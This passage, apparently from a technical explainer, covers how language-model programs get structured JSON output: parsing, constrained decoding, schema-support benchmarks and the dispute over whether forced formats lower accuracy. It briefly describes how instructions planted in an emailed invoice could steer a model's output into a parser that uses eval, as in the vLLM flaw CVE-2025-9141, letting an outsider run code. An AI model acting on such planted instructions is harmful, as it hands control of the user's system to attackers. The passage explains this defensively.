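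Some tasks can be done with a partial answer. *Constraint-First Reasoning* (2026), a method for solving mathematics problems, begins with a model call that lists a problem's constraints as JSON, and 3.2% of these calls returned malformed text. A pattern search recovered the key fields from most of these responses, and the program used its fallback in only 0.8% of calls.

### Why a parser must never run the text

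Models sometimes write data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks, as in LangChain's film example. Python's built-in function `eval` can turn such text into data, but it is an unsafe substitute for a JSON parser because it runs any Python expression, including one that deletes files or sends passwords to another computer. The model's output depends on text from outside, and anyone can email an invoice that contains instructions to the model. A program that passes the response to `eval` may therefore let the sender of an email run code on the program's computer.

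A flaw of this kind appeared in vLLM, widely used software for running language models on a company's own servers. Its parser for the Qwen3-Coder model handled tool calls, structured messages in which a model asks the surrounding software to run a named function with given arguments. The parser used `eval` to convert arguments whose type it did not recognise. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025), any authenticated user who could get the model to pass code as an argument could run that code on the server. CIRCL, a computer-security centre in Luxembourg, lists the flaw as present from version 0.10.0 and fixed in 0.10.1.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates its impact "Important" rather than "Critical" because an attacker needs a valid login.

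A JSON parser does not have this problem because it only builds data. Python's standard library has `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts plain values in Python's notation, such as numbers, strings and lists, and rejects function calls. Programs that run generated code on purpose, like LeetCode's judge, need to run it in an isolated environment with no access to anything valuable.

### Better first attempts

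A retry loop has to correct the same mistake on every request. If most failures have one cause, a better prompt may remove that cause permanently. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Correct Isn't Usable* with mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. They measured "output accuracy", the share of responses that are both correct and valid JSON with the required fields. They used three downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, for a smaller comparison, GPT-4o.

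Their own system, AloLab, rewrites the prompt automatically. In each round it runs the target model on sample problems and checks the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for patterns in the failures and writes a new prompt. The first of the four rounds uses a simple hand-written prompt. After the last round, AloLab keeps the prompt that did best on a separate set of problems. The table gives output accuracy on 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems.

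| Model | No system prompt | Hand-written prompt | JSON syntax enforced | Syntax enforced, plus a prompt | AloLab's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested | 95.2% |

The first column shows little because the prompts in that condition didn't ask for JSON. The two columns for enforced syntax come from prompts without explicit format instructions, so they don't test a full schema. The comparison between the hand-written and optimised prompts is more useful, but part of the difference comes from a strict parser. GPT-4o and Gemma scored zero with the hand-written prompt because they wrapped every answer in a code fence. When Galeone and colleagues recovered the answers with a more tolerant parser, GPT-4o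 had 95.7% right and Gemma 88.4%, slightly better than with AloLab's prompt, so for these two models a few lines of code would have done as well as the optimiser.

Prompt changes helped more where removing fences could not fix the output. On MATH, a harder collection, the hand-written prompt required Llama to answer in LaTeX, a notation for formulas that uses many backslashes. Backslashes have a special meaning in JSON, and only 47.4% of the responses were valid. AloLab's second prompt specified plain text, such as `3/4` for a fraction. Validity rose to 77.9%, and output accuracy rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. A person who read a few of the failed responses could have made the same change.

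The results varied between optimisation runs, especially for Qwen. One of its five GSM8K runs ended no better than the hand-written prompt, and two MATH runs settled on a LaTeX format the parser did not recognise. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku as the optimiser, Llama's average on GSM8K fell from 84% to 61%, and three of the five runs stayed below 50%. Five runs for one model and one problem set took about 5,000 to 10,000 calls to the target model. Later requests need no extra calls, but after changing models a developer would probably have to retest the prompt and perhaps repeat the optimisation.

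The best way of asking also depends on the model. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) compared five strategies on 22 downloadable models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The strategies combined two choices: whether the prompt included the schema and an example, and whether the `format` setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally, required JSON in general or a particular schema. The 995 test messages imitated office email, such as sick-leave requests and equipment loans. GPT-4o invented the records and turned them into messages, which the researchers checked by hand. Each strategy produced 21,890 responses.

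| `format` setting | Schema and example in prompt | Fully correct records | No usable record | Models for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | No | 2,271 | 726 | 0 |
| Not used | Yes | 7,791 | 1,597 | 11 |
| JSON | Yes | 6,800 | 445 | 3 |
| Schema | No | 6,129 | 135 | 0 |
| Schema | Yes | 7,646 | 18 | 8 |

Prompting alone produced the most correct records but also the most failures, many of them from the small Phi-3 models. Adding the schema to the `format` setting cut failures from 7.3% of responses to 0.08%, but slightly reduced the number of correct records. The drop was larger for some models. DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters produced 433 perfect records with the prompt alone and 364 when the schema was also enforced. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better with the schema enforced, because it had often left out required fields.

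A record counted as fully correct only if it matched the reference exactly, including free text such as the description of a computer fault. Even GPT-4o's records matched exactly for only about half the messages, so some of the mistakes are probably harmless rewording. Others are wrong values in records that fit the schema. With the schema enforced, every faulty record from the DeepSeek-R1 models above 1.5 billion parameters contained at least one wrong value, and almost none had missing values. Instructor's loop would accept such records on the first attempt unless the developer had written a check on the values, such as `adds_up`.

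## OpenAI's Structured Outputs: allowing only valid tokens

Instructor rejects a bad response after the model has written it. OpenAI's Structured Outputs, released in August 2024, prevents most bad responses by blocking every token that would break the developer's schema as the model writes.

OpenAI's earlier attempt was JSON mode, introduced at its 2023 developer conference. It was meant only to produce output that parses, and it took no schema. Developers also had to ask for JSON in the prompt. OpenAI warns that without that instruction the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit, so the API returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the context. Developers who wanted particular fields could describe a function to the model and read the arguments of the resulting tool call. Willison did this in a data-extraction plugin, with a function he never intended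 to run. In his experience, both methods usually worked, but neither guaranteed valid JSON.

In OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the company reported that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored under 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%, and the same model scored 100% with constrained decoding switched on. GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ in much more than schema training, so the rise from under 40% to 93% doesn't show how much that training helped. The rise from 93% to 100% is a cleaner comparison because only the decoding changed. The scores measure only the form of the output, not whether the values were right.

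### From a schema to a list of permitted tokens

OpenAI explains the method with a schema for a single number:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"value": {"type": "number"}},
  "required": ["value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The API first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which texts are valid. A simplified version, without spaces, exponents or JSON's ban on leading zeros, looks like this:

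```
object ::= '{' '"value"' ':' number '}'
number ::= '-'? digits ('.' digits)?
digits ::= [0-9]+
```

Single quotation marks enclose literal characters, a question mark makes the preceding part optional, and a plus sign means one or more of it. Before each token, the software works out which tokens these rules allow next.

| Text so far | Examples of permitted tokens | Examples of blocked tokens |
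|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{`, `{"` | `Here`, `[`, a code fence |
| `{"val` | `u`, `ue`, `ue"` | `{`, `id`, `"` |
| `{"value":` | `-`, `4`, `42` | `"`, `null` |
| `{"value":4` | `2`, `.`, `}` | `,`, `{` |
| `{"value":42}` | the token that ends the response | all others |

Every valid answer starts with an opening brace, so the software permits `{` at the start, along with longer tokens that begin with it. After `{"val`, the next character must be `u`, because the schema has one field, `value`, and forbids any others. Ordinary JSON would allow a brace there, since a field name can contain almost any character, but this schema does not. The first row also shows why the code fences of 2023 cannot appear, since they begin with a backtick and the response must begin with a brace.

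To block a token, the software sets its logit to minus infinity, as Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) describe in *XGrammar*, a paper on an open-source tool of the same name. The softmax function then gives the token a probability of zero. The permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens and $p_i$ is a token's original probability, its new probability is

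$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in A$$

Suppose two digits have probabilities of 50% and 25%, and a quotation mark has the remaining 25%. Blocking the quotation mark raises the digits to 67% and 33%. The software then picks a token, moves to the new position in the grammar and works out which tokens are allowed next. OpenAI calls this dynamic constrained decoding because the allowed tokens change as the output grows. The list of allowed tokens (the mask) only removes options, so a model that samples from the remaining ones can still give different valid records for the same invoice.

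Blocking invalid tokens one at a time gives different results from retrying until a response passes. In the earlier retry example, discarding every response with the invalid `1,240.50` raised the share of wrong totals from 10% to 14%. With a mask, 90% of responses still begin with the correct first digit, `1`. The mask blocks a comma after the `1` because the total is the last field. If the only other continuation is `240.50`, all of those responses are correct, and the share of wrong totals stays at 10%.

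The mask can cause a worse error when another field follows the number. In the `Invoice` class from the Instructor example, `net` comes before `tax`. If the model starts to write the net amount as `1,033.75`, the grammar accepts the comma as the separator between two fields. It then blocks the `0`, because a field name has to come next, and the record ends up with a net amount of 1. The record fits the schema, so only a check on the values, such as `adds_up`, would reject it. Researchers disagree about how often enforcing a format lowers accuracy in practice.

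### Why nested data needs a stack

For the `value` schema, software can track its position in the output with a finite-state machine, a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them as each character arrives. One state might mean "after the opening brace" and another "inside the number". Finite-state machines can also run regular expressions, such as the pattern that extracted code from fences.

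A finite-state machine has no memory beyond its current state, so it can't reliably match brackets in data that can nest to any depth. If a machine with 100 states reads 100 opening brackets in a row, it passes through 101 depths, counting the start, so at least two depths must share a state. The machine then treats those two depths identically, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

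A schema allows unlimited nesting when it is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. Google's Gemini documentation gives the example of an organisation chart, where each employee's record contains a list of other employees' records. Without the ID numbers, a chart might have got this far:

```
{"name": "Alice", "reports": [{"name": "Bob", "reports": [{"name": "David", "reports": []
```

Five brackets are still open: Alice's record and list, Bob's record and list, and David's record. To finish here, the model must write `}]}]}`, although it could add more employees before closing either list.

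A context-free grammar can describe nesting of any depth because its rules can refer to themselves. The software that follows such a grammar, called a pushdown automaton, has a stack as well as states. It puts a marker on the stack when it enters a nested rule and removes the top marker when the rule is complete, so the top marker always shows which bracket to close next. OpenAI chose context-free grammars for this reason, and its example is a schema for web pages in which any component can contain further components. A finite-state machine can handle a limited depth if it has a separate copy of its states for each level, but this soon requires many states. For a flat record like the Harlow invoice, either approach works.

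### Outlines, XGrammar and the cost of checking

Developers who ran downloadable models themselves had this kind of guarantee before OpenAI's customers did. Willison mentions jsonformer and the grammars in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. OpenAI credits five open-source libraries in its announcement: jsonformer, Instructor, Outlines, Guidance and Lark.

Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf described the method behind Outlines in 2023. Outlines turns a JSON Schema into a regular expression and works out the permitted tokens for every state before generation begins. Each generation step is then a lookup, but the preparation can take several seconds, and a regular expression cannot express a recursive schema.

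XGrammar, which appeared in November 2024, uses a pushdown automaton instead. A simple implementation would be slow because it would check every token in the model's vocabulary against the grammar at every step, and Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. It also couldn't store all the answers in advance, because the stack can grow without limit. Dong and colleagues found that the stack doesn't affect whether most tokens are valid. Inside a piece of text, for example, the token `abc` is valid whatever surrounds the text. The token `"]`, which ends the text and closes a list, is valid only if the text is in a list, so the software has to check the stack.

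For Llama 3.1 and a general JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens had to be checked against the stack. Looking ahead at what could follow each rule cut that number to 120. XGrammar computes once whether each of the other tokens is valid and stores the results in a compact format that takes 0.46 megabytes instead of 160. It does its remaining work while the graphics processor runs the model. Dong and colleagues report up to 100 times less delay per token than earlier tools for context-free grammars.

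*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several tools with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On schemas taken from function signatures, the median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds without constraints, 30.0 with llama.cpp and 30.3 with Outlines, which also needed 3.5 seconds of preparation. Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds. When the grammar permits only one continuation, Guidance writes it without running the model. About half of the 72 characters in the Harlow record follow from the schema alone, so this saves considerable time on a short record. XGrammar did not work with llama.cpp, so the researchers ran it in a slower setup, where it took 66.8 milliseconds and Guidance took 36.9.

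Agents, which are programs that let a model call tools repeatedly, have made preparation time more important. One request may offer the model hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, and the next may offer a different set. The response can also switch between free text and tool calls. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces the opening tag of a tool call, then applies that tool's grammar until the call is complete. It reuses stored results for parts that different schemas share and prepares most of the rest as the model reaches it. Li and colleagues found that preparation was more than six times as fast as with earlier tools. They have built XGrammar-2 into vLLM and SGLang, another open-source program for serving models.

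### Real schemas and JSONSchemaBench

A schema can be valid JSON Schema and still contain features that a tool does not enforce. Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens using 9,558 real schemas. About 6,000 came from public code on GitHub, and others came from sources such as *The Washington Post* and Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. They tested late-2024 versions of six tools: Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines, XGrammar, OpenAI's API and Google's Gemini API.

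The first column below shows the share of schemas whose features the tool fully supported, judging by its documentation. The other columns show how many the tool accepted and how many led to valid output in two groups of GitHub schemas. "Easy" schemas had 10 to 30 fields and "hard" ones had 100 to 500.

| Tool | All features supported | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
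|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 70% | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 66% | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 60% | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 53% | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 33% | 8% | 7% | under 1% | not reported |
| No constraint | n/a | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |

The open-source tools and the unconstrained baseline used a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, so their output figures are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI and Google. Outlines scored low mainly because of a 40-second time limit. It needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for some common features, such as a minimum number of list items.

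OpenAI accepted few schemas, but when it did accept one, its output was valid 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the group of schemas. Many of the rejections probably happened because OpenAI requires every field to be mandatory and forbids extra fields, and most public schemas were not written that way. A developer who controls the schema can usually rewrite it to follow these rules. On the function signatures, which are simpler, OpenAI accepted 89% and Gemini 86%, and all of the resulting output was valid. OpenAI has since added features, and its current guide lists text patterns, date formats and limits on numbers as supported, all of which the 2024 documentation left out.

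A tool that accepts a schema and then ignores part of it does more harm than one that rejects the schema, because the developer finds out about a rejection immediately. If a tool ignored the line `"format": "date"` in the Harlow schema, the model could return "4 March 2026", and a developer who trusted the guarantee would no longer have a validator to catch it. Geng and colleagues call such a tool under-constrained. An over-constrained tool blocks some output that the schema allows, which may force the model away from the right answer.

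They looked for both faults using the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples. After they removed tests that did not apply, 43 categories remained, each covering one feature or a group of related ones. The table shows the number of categories in which each fault occurred at least once.

| Fault | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
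| Rejected a schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Blocked valid output | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Allowed invalid output | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar rejected the fewest schemas but allowed invalid output in 38 categories. The output can still be valid if the model follows the schema without help, and XGrammar did well on the easy schemas. But the caller cannot tell which parts of the schema the tool enforces. Running an ordinary validator on the parsed response takes almost no compute and shows whether the response matches the schema.

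### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a tool that enforces the whole schema does not guarantee a usable response. Each of the remaining failures needs its own check.

| Failure | Check |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The `refusal` field (OpenAI) or a finish reason of `refusal` (Anthropic) |
| Output cut off at the length limit | A finish reason of `length` (OpenAI) or `max_tokens` (Anthropic) |
| Unsupported schema feature | An error when sending the request, or `strict: false` in the response |
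| Several tool calls in one response | A validator on the arguments of each call |
| Wrong value in the right form | A comparison with the source, or a rule such as `adds_up` |

A strict mask would make refusals impossible, since "I'm sorry" does not begin with a brace. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore let refusals bypass the schema, so a program that parses the response without first checking for a refusal will fail.

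Constrained decoding can itself cause cut-off output. Masking invalid tokens does not make the model finish, and JSON allows text and lists of any length. In a comment that Willison quotes, Ted Sanders of OpenAI described such failures as "rarer but more catastrophic". A model can get stuck producing valid output without ever closing the object, so the caller waits perhaps a minute for the request to reach its token limit and pays for all of it. Sanders gave this as one reason strict enforcement was optional, along with the slow first request for each new schema and the schema features that OpenAI did not support. He still recommended strict enforcement in 99% of cases. Capping output tokens at a few times the expected length limits the cost, as long as the cap leaves room for any reasoning the model does first.

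OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar problem with grammars that developers write themselves. OpenAI lets developers use these grammars to constrain tool inputs, and enforces them with LLGuidance, the engine inside Guidance. If the grammar is too complex, the model may produce long or repetitive text that fits the grammar but makes no sense. OpenAI advises simplifying the grammar, adding examples to the prompt or giving the model more room to reason.

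Unsupported schema features usually cause an error, except in tool calls through OpenAI's newer Responses API when the developer leaves out the `strict` setting. The API then tries to adapt the schema to its rules. If it can't, it falls back to ordinary tool calling, in which the model tries to follow the schema but nothing enforces it. The request still succeeds, and the only sign of the fallback is `strict: false` in the tool's entry in the response. The older Chat Completions API does not enforce the schema unless the developer asks. With `strict: true`, either API enforces the schema or returns an error if the schema is unsuitable.

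At the 2024 launch, the guarantee did not cover responses in which the model called several functions at once, and OpenAI told developers to turn off these parallel calls. Its current guide lists only fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further, as losing strict mode when they make parallel calls. For example, Mercer Dental's software might let a model call `record_invoice` once for each invoice attached to an email. If that model is fine-tuned, the software should set `parallel_tool_calls` to `false` or validate every call.

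A mask also gives the model no description of the schema or of what each field should contain. It blocks a wrong field name only when the model is about to write it. This fits Tenckhoff and colleagues' results with downloadable models, where enforcing the schema produced more records that were fully correct when the prompt also contained the schema and an example. Anthropic's API automatically adds an explanation of the expected format to the prompt, and the developer pays for the extra tokens.

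### The providers' guarantees in late 2026

Anthropic offered schema enforcement 15 months after OpenAI. *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) dates the public test version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, to 14 November 2025 and the general release to 4 February 2026. The feature now covers all of Anthropic's current models. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same guarantee for the arguments of tool calls. Google's Gemini API also has a schema setting, but Google describes it more cautiously.

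| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated guarantee | Output matches the schema, apart from refusals and cut-offs | Output matches the schema "in most cases" | Syntactically correct JSON; developers should validate the values |
| Optional fields | No, but a field may be `null` | Up to 24 per request | Yes |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits such as `minimum` | Yes | No | Yes |
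| Extra fields | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them | Schema may allow them |

Besides refusals and cut-offs, Anthropic lists a smaller exception. When a schema restricts a field to fixed values, the model may return one of them with different capitalisation. If Mercer Dental's software sorted invoices into "Office supplies" and "Dental equipment", it could receive "Office Supplies" with a normal finish reason and no error. A program that matches the text exactly would fail to find the category. Anthropic advises ignoring capitalisation when comparing such values.

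Large schemas run into other limits. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting. Anthropic allows 20 strict tools in a request and 16 fields that accept more than one type, including any field that may be `null`. It stops preparing a grammar after 180 seconds. It warns that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, so making fields mandatory can simplify a schema that is too complex. Google says only that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

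A schema that works with one provider may therefore fail with another. The three-field Harlow schema uses only features that all three providers support. If the developer adds `"minimum": 0` to the total to rule out negative amounts, OpenAI and Google accept the schema, but Anthropic's API returns an error. Anthropic's Python library avoids the error by moving the limit from the schema into the field's description, where the model can read it. The library's `parse` method then checks the response against the original schema. The model could still write a negative total, which would fail this check, and the program would have to ask again, as it would with Instructor.

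## The dispute over whether a forced format lowers accuracy

Guaranteeing that output matches a schema isn't worthwhile if it makes the answers worse. In August 2024, the month OpenAI released Structured Outputs, Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter ones generally lowered it more. The makers of Outlines disputed this, and in 2026 researchers still disagreed about the size and cause of the effect.

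### What Tam and colleagues measured

Three of the tasks needed reasoning. GSM8K, which Galeone and colleagues also used, is a collection of arithmetic word problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, and in Shuffled Objects it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. The other four tasks were classification, including DDXPlus, where the model picks a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues ran five models with nine prompts per task, combining three wordings of the task with three wordings of the format.

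They compared free text with JSON mode, a prompt that described a schema, and a two-step method in which the model answered freely and then converted its answer. The schemas had only two fields, reasoning and answer. To score free text, they had Claude 3 Haiku extract the final answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models.

| Model | Task | Free text | JSON schema in the prompt | JSON mode |
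|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | DDXPlus | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | DDXPlus | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
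| Llama 3 8B | DDXPlus | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

JSON mode sharply lowered scores on Last Letter but doubled Gemini's score on the diagnosis task. The two-step method scored nearly the same as free text for most models.

Tam and colleagues argue that parse failures do not explain the accuracy losses. They are right about GPT-3.5, since only 0.13% of its JSON answers on GSM8K failed to parse. But Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt contained a schema, and 60% of those responses did not parse. Parse failures could account for most of that fall and most of Llama's on the same task. When Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku reformat the broken responses, the JSON and YAML scores improved.

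Wording also mattered a great deal. GPT-3.5's 25.2% on Last Letter is an average over nine prompts with a standard deviation of 29 points.

### The reply from the makers of Outlines

The company .txt, which makes Outlines, published Will Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*, in November 2024. Kurt had looked through the 12 gigabytes of responses that Tam and colleagues had released.

Kurt's objection to the prompts is valid. For Llama on Last Letter, the saved JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, refer to JSON or give a schema. The free-text prompt that Kurt examined specified the response format. Comparing results from these two prompts can't show how much JSON mode lowers accuracy.

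The objection to using Claude as a parser is weaker. Kurt rescored one set of Llama's saved free-text answers and found 35% correct with a strict pattern, 57% with Claude's extraction and 61% with a few looser patterns written by hand. So Claude's extraction slightly understated the free-text score in this case. The strict pattern's low score shows that a program reading free text needs a tolerant parser, which a schema makes unnecessary.

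Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts.

| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt concluded that structured generation improves performance, but the results support only the weaker claim that it did no harm on these tasks. On Last Letter, structured generation gained six correct answers out of 150, which is less than one standard error.

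Kurt's comparison on GSM8K and Last Letter has a further limit. Both of his prompts asked for JSON, and the two runs differed only in whether Outlines enforced it, so the comparison isolates the effect of enforcement. Tam and colleagues had compared JSON with free text, so their result also included any harm from asking for JSON.

Dylan Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and rewrote the unstructured GSM8K and Last Letter prompts to ask for ordinary text. Kurt's conclusion held for Llama, with no loss larger than about half a point. With GPT-4o-mini, free text and an enforced schema had similar accuracy on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects free text scored 95.1% and the schema 89.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Castillo adjusted the prompts further but could not close the gap. Tam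 and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini with an enforced schema had found much smaller differences, in both directions.

### When the schema asks for the answer first

One cause of the low scores is the order of the fields. Tam and colleagues found that all of GPT-3.5's JSON-mode responses on Last Letter put the `answer` field before the `reason` field. Because the model writes one token at a time, reasoning that comes after the answer can't influence it.

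One GSM8K problem asks what Eliza earns for 45 hours at $10 an hour, with 1.2 times that rate after the first 40. In free text, the model writes that 40 hours earn $400 and five overtime hours earn $60, and then adds the two amounts. If the response has to begin with `{"answer": `, the model must produce 460 before writing any of these steps. It can do some calculation internally, but it has no written intermediate results to work from.

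A JSON parser ignores field order, so the program would never report that the model had put its answer before its reasoning. JSON mode could not prevent this either, because it took no schema. A schema with no reasoning field has the same effect as one that puts the answer first.

### How blocking tokens changes the distribution

Token blocking can also change which answers a model gives when the schema leaves room for reasoning. The software permits any token that some valid text could follow, however unlikely the model is to write that text. Suppose a model opens with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and then finishes with valid text 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Without blocking, A and B would be equally common among the valid outputs. With blocking, every output that finishes is valid, but 90% of outputs still open with A.

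| Opening | Model's probability | Chance of valid text after it | Opening and valid | Share when retrying until valid | Share with token blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% | 50% | 10% |

Without a forced format, 18% of responses are valid, so a retry loop would need 5.6 attempts on average. Half of the responses it kept would begin with A. Token blocking permits both openings, because valid text can follow either, so 90% of responses still begin with A. In 82% of responses, the mask then has to block a token that the model would otherwise have written. The Harlow record whose net amount became 1 is an example.

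The distortion can be large. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts `00000` and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings, so each should appear 1/17 of the time. With token blocking, half of all responses start with 0 and must continue with four more zeros, so `00000` appears half the time and each of the other 16 strings appears 1/32 of the time.

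Kanghee Park and colleagues gave the name grammar-aligned decoding, in 2024, to sampling that avoids this distortion. The goal is the model's own distribution over valid texts, which is also what a retry loop produces. If $p(w)$ is the model's probability for the next token $w$, and $c(w)$ is the chance that the model would finish with valid text after writing it, the corrected probability is

$$p^*(w) = \frac{p(w)\,c(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(w')\,c(w')}$$

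For A and B, both products are 0.09, so the split is even. Ordinary token blocking in effect treats $c(w)$ as 1 whenever it is above zero.

Calculating $c(w)$ exactly would mean considering every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, approximates it from past failures, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Whenever a sampled text is invalid, the software subtracts that text's probability from the route that led to it, then samples again. This works well if a few common errors account for most failures. If there are many different errors, ASAp has to find each one separately and becomes about as slow as plain retrying, according to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024).

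Matching the model's own distribution doesn't guarantee better answers. If the correct answers in the example usually began with A, plain token blocking would produce them more often than the corrected method.

### Does the prompt or the mask do the damage?

In 2026, two research groups tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it and reached opposite conclusions.

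Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, attribute the loss of accuracy to the mask. They measure the mask's distortion at each token as $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the distortion is 0.01, and if $\alpha$ is 0.01, it is 4.6. The distortions add up over the response and are often large at the start, where the model is more likely to write "The answer is" than an opening brace.

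A large distortion need not cause a wrong answer. Every valid response shares the opening brace, so forcing it does not favour one valid response over another. But the model then has to continue from text it would rarely have written, and that can affect the answer. In Reddy and colleagues' example, the model has to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ for $x$, and the schema has only an `answer` field. With token blocking, the model answered 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, instead of 14.

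Their remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft, then use token blocking to produce the structured answer with the draft still in context. The draft makes both the JSON punctuation and the right answer more probable. They tested this on 500 problems from the MATH collection. The schema put a list of steps before the answer, so the order of the fields can't explain the losses.

| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced | Draft first, then enforced |
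|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the schema lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. Drafting recovered much of the loss, but the 7-billion-parameter model still scored almost 19 points lower than it did with a plain prompt.

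Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the prompt's request for a format. They tested six downloadable models and four hosted ones on mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. For the downloadable models, 39 combinations of model, reasoning task and format showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of them, the effect was already present when the prompt merely asked for the format, and the other three showed a loss from enforcement alone. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had also worked with Park on grammar-aligned decoding, so they had no obvious reason to play down the decoder's part.

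Some of the conflict comes from averaging. In the one setting that closely resembles Reddy and colleagues' experiment, JSON on MATH problems, Lee and colleagues' downloadable models lost about 7 points on average without enforcement and 11 with it. The mask therefore added about 4 points of loss, far less than 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues also used newer models. Scoring may matter too. When Lee and colleagues had a model judge the answers instead of a fixed matching program, the average loss on MATH shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6, because the program had been missing correct answers inside the markup. Kurt had made a related complaint about how researchers read the responses.

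A pipeline can use an answer only if it is both correct and validly formatted, so prompting for a format and enforcing it should be compared on that basis. By that measure, the 14-billion-parameter model in Reddy and colleagues' tests scored 47.0% on MATH with prompting and 47.6% with enforcement, and the two methods differed by no more than 3.4 points for any of the six models. Many of the correct answers that enforcement seemed to lose were probably in responses that a strict parser could not have read anyway, though a more tolerant one might have recovered some.

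Newer hosted models show little of this loss in accuracy. With JSON enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.4 to 3.0 points higher than in free text on Lee and colleagues' three reasoning tasks, and Grok 4.1 Fast also gained. GPT-5.4 nano's JSON scores were within a few points of its free-text scores, but with XML, a markup format, enforced instead, it lost 59 points on MATH. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered mainly JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so confounding may have produced some of the earlier findings.

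### Small models and valid wrong answers

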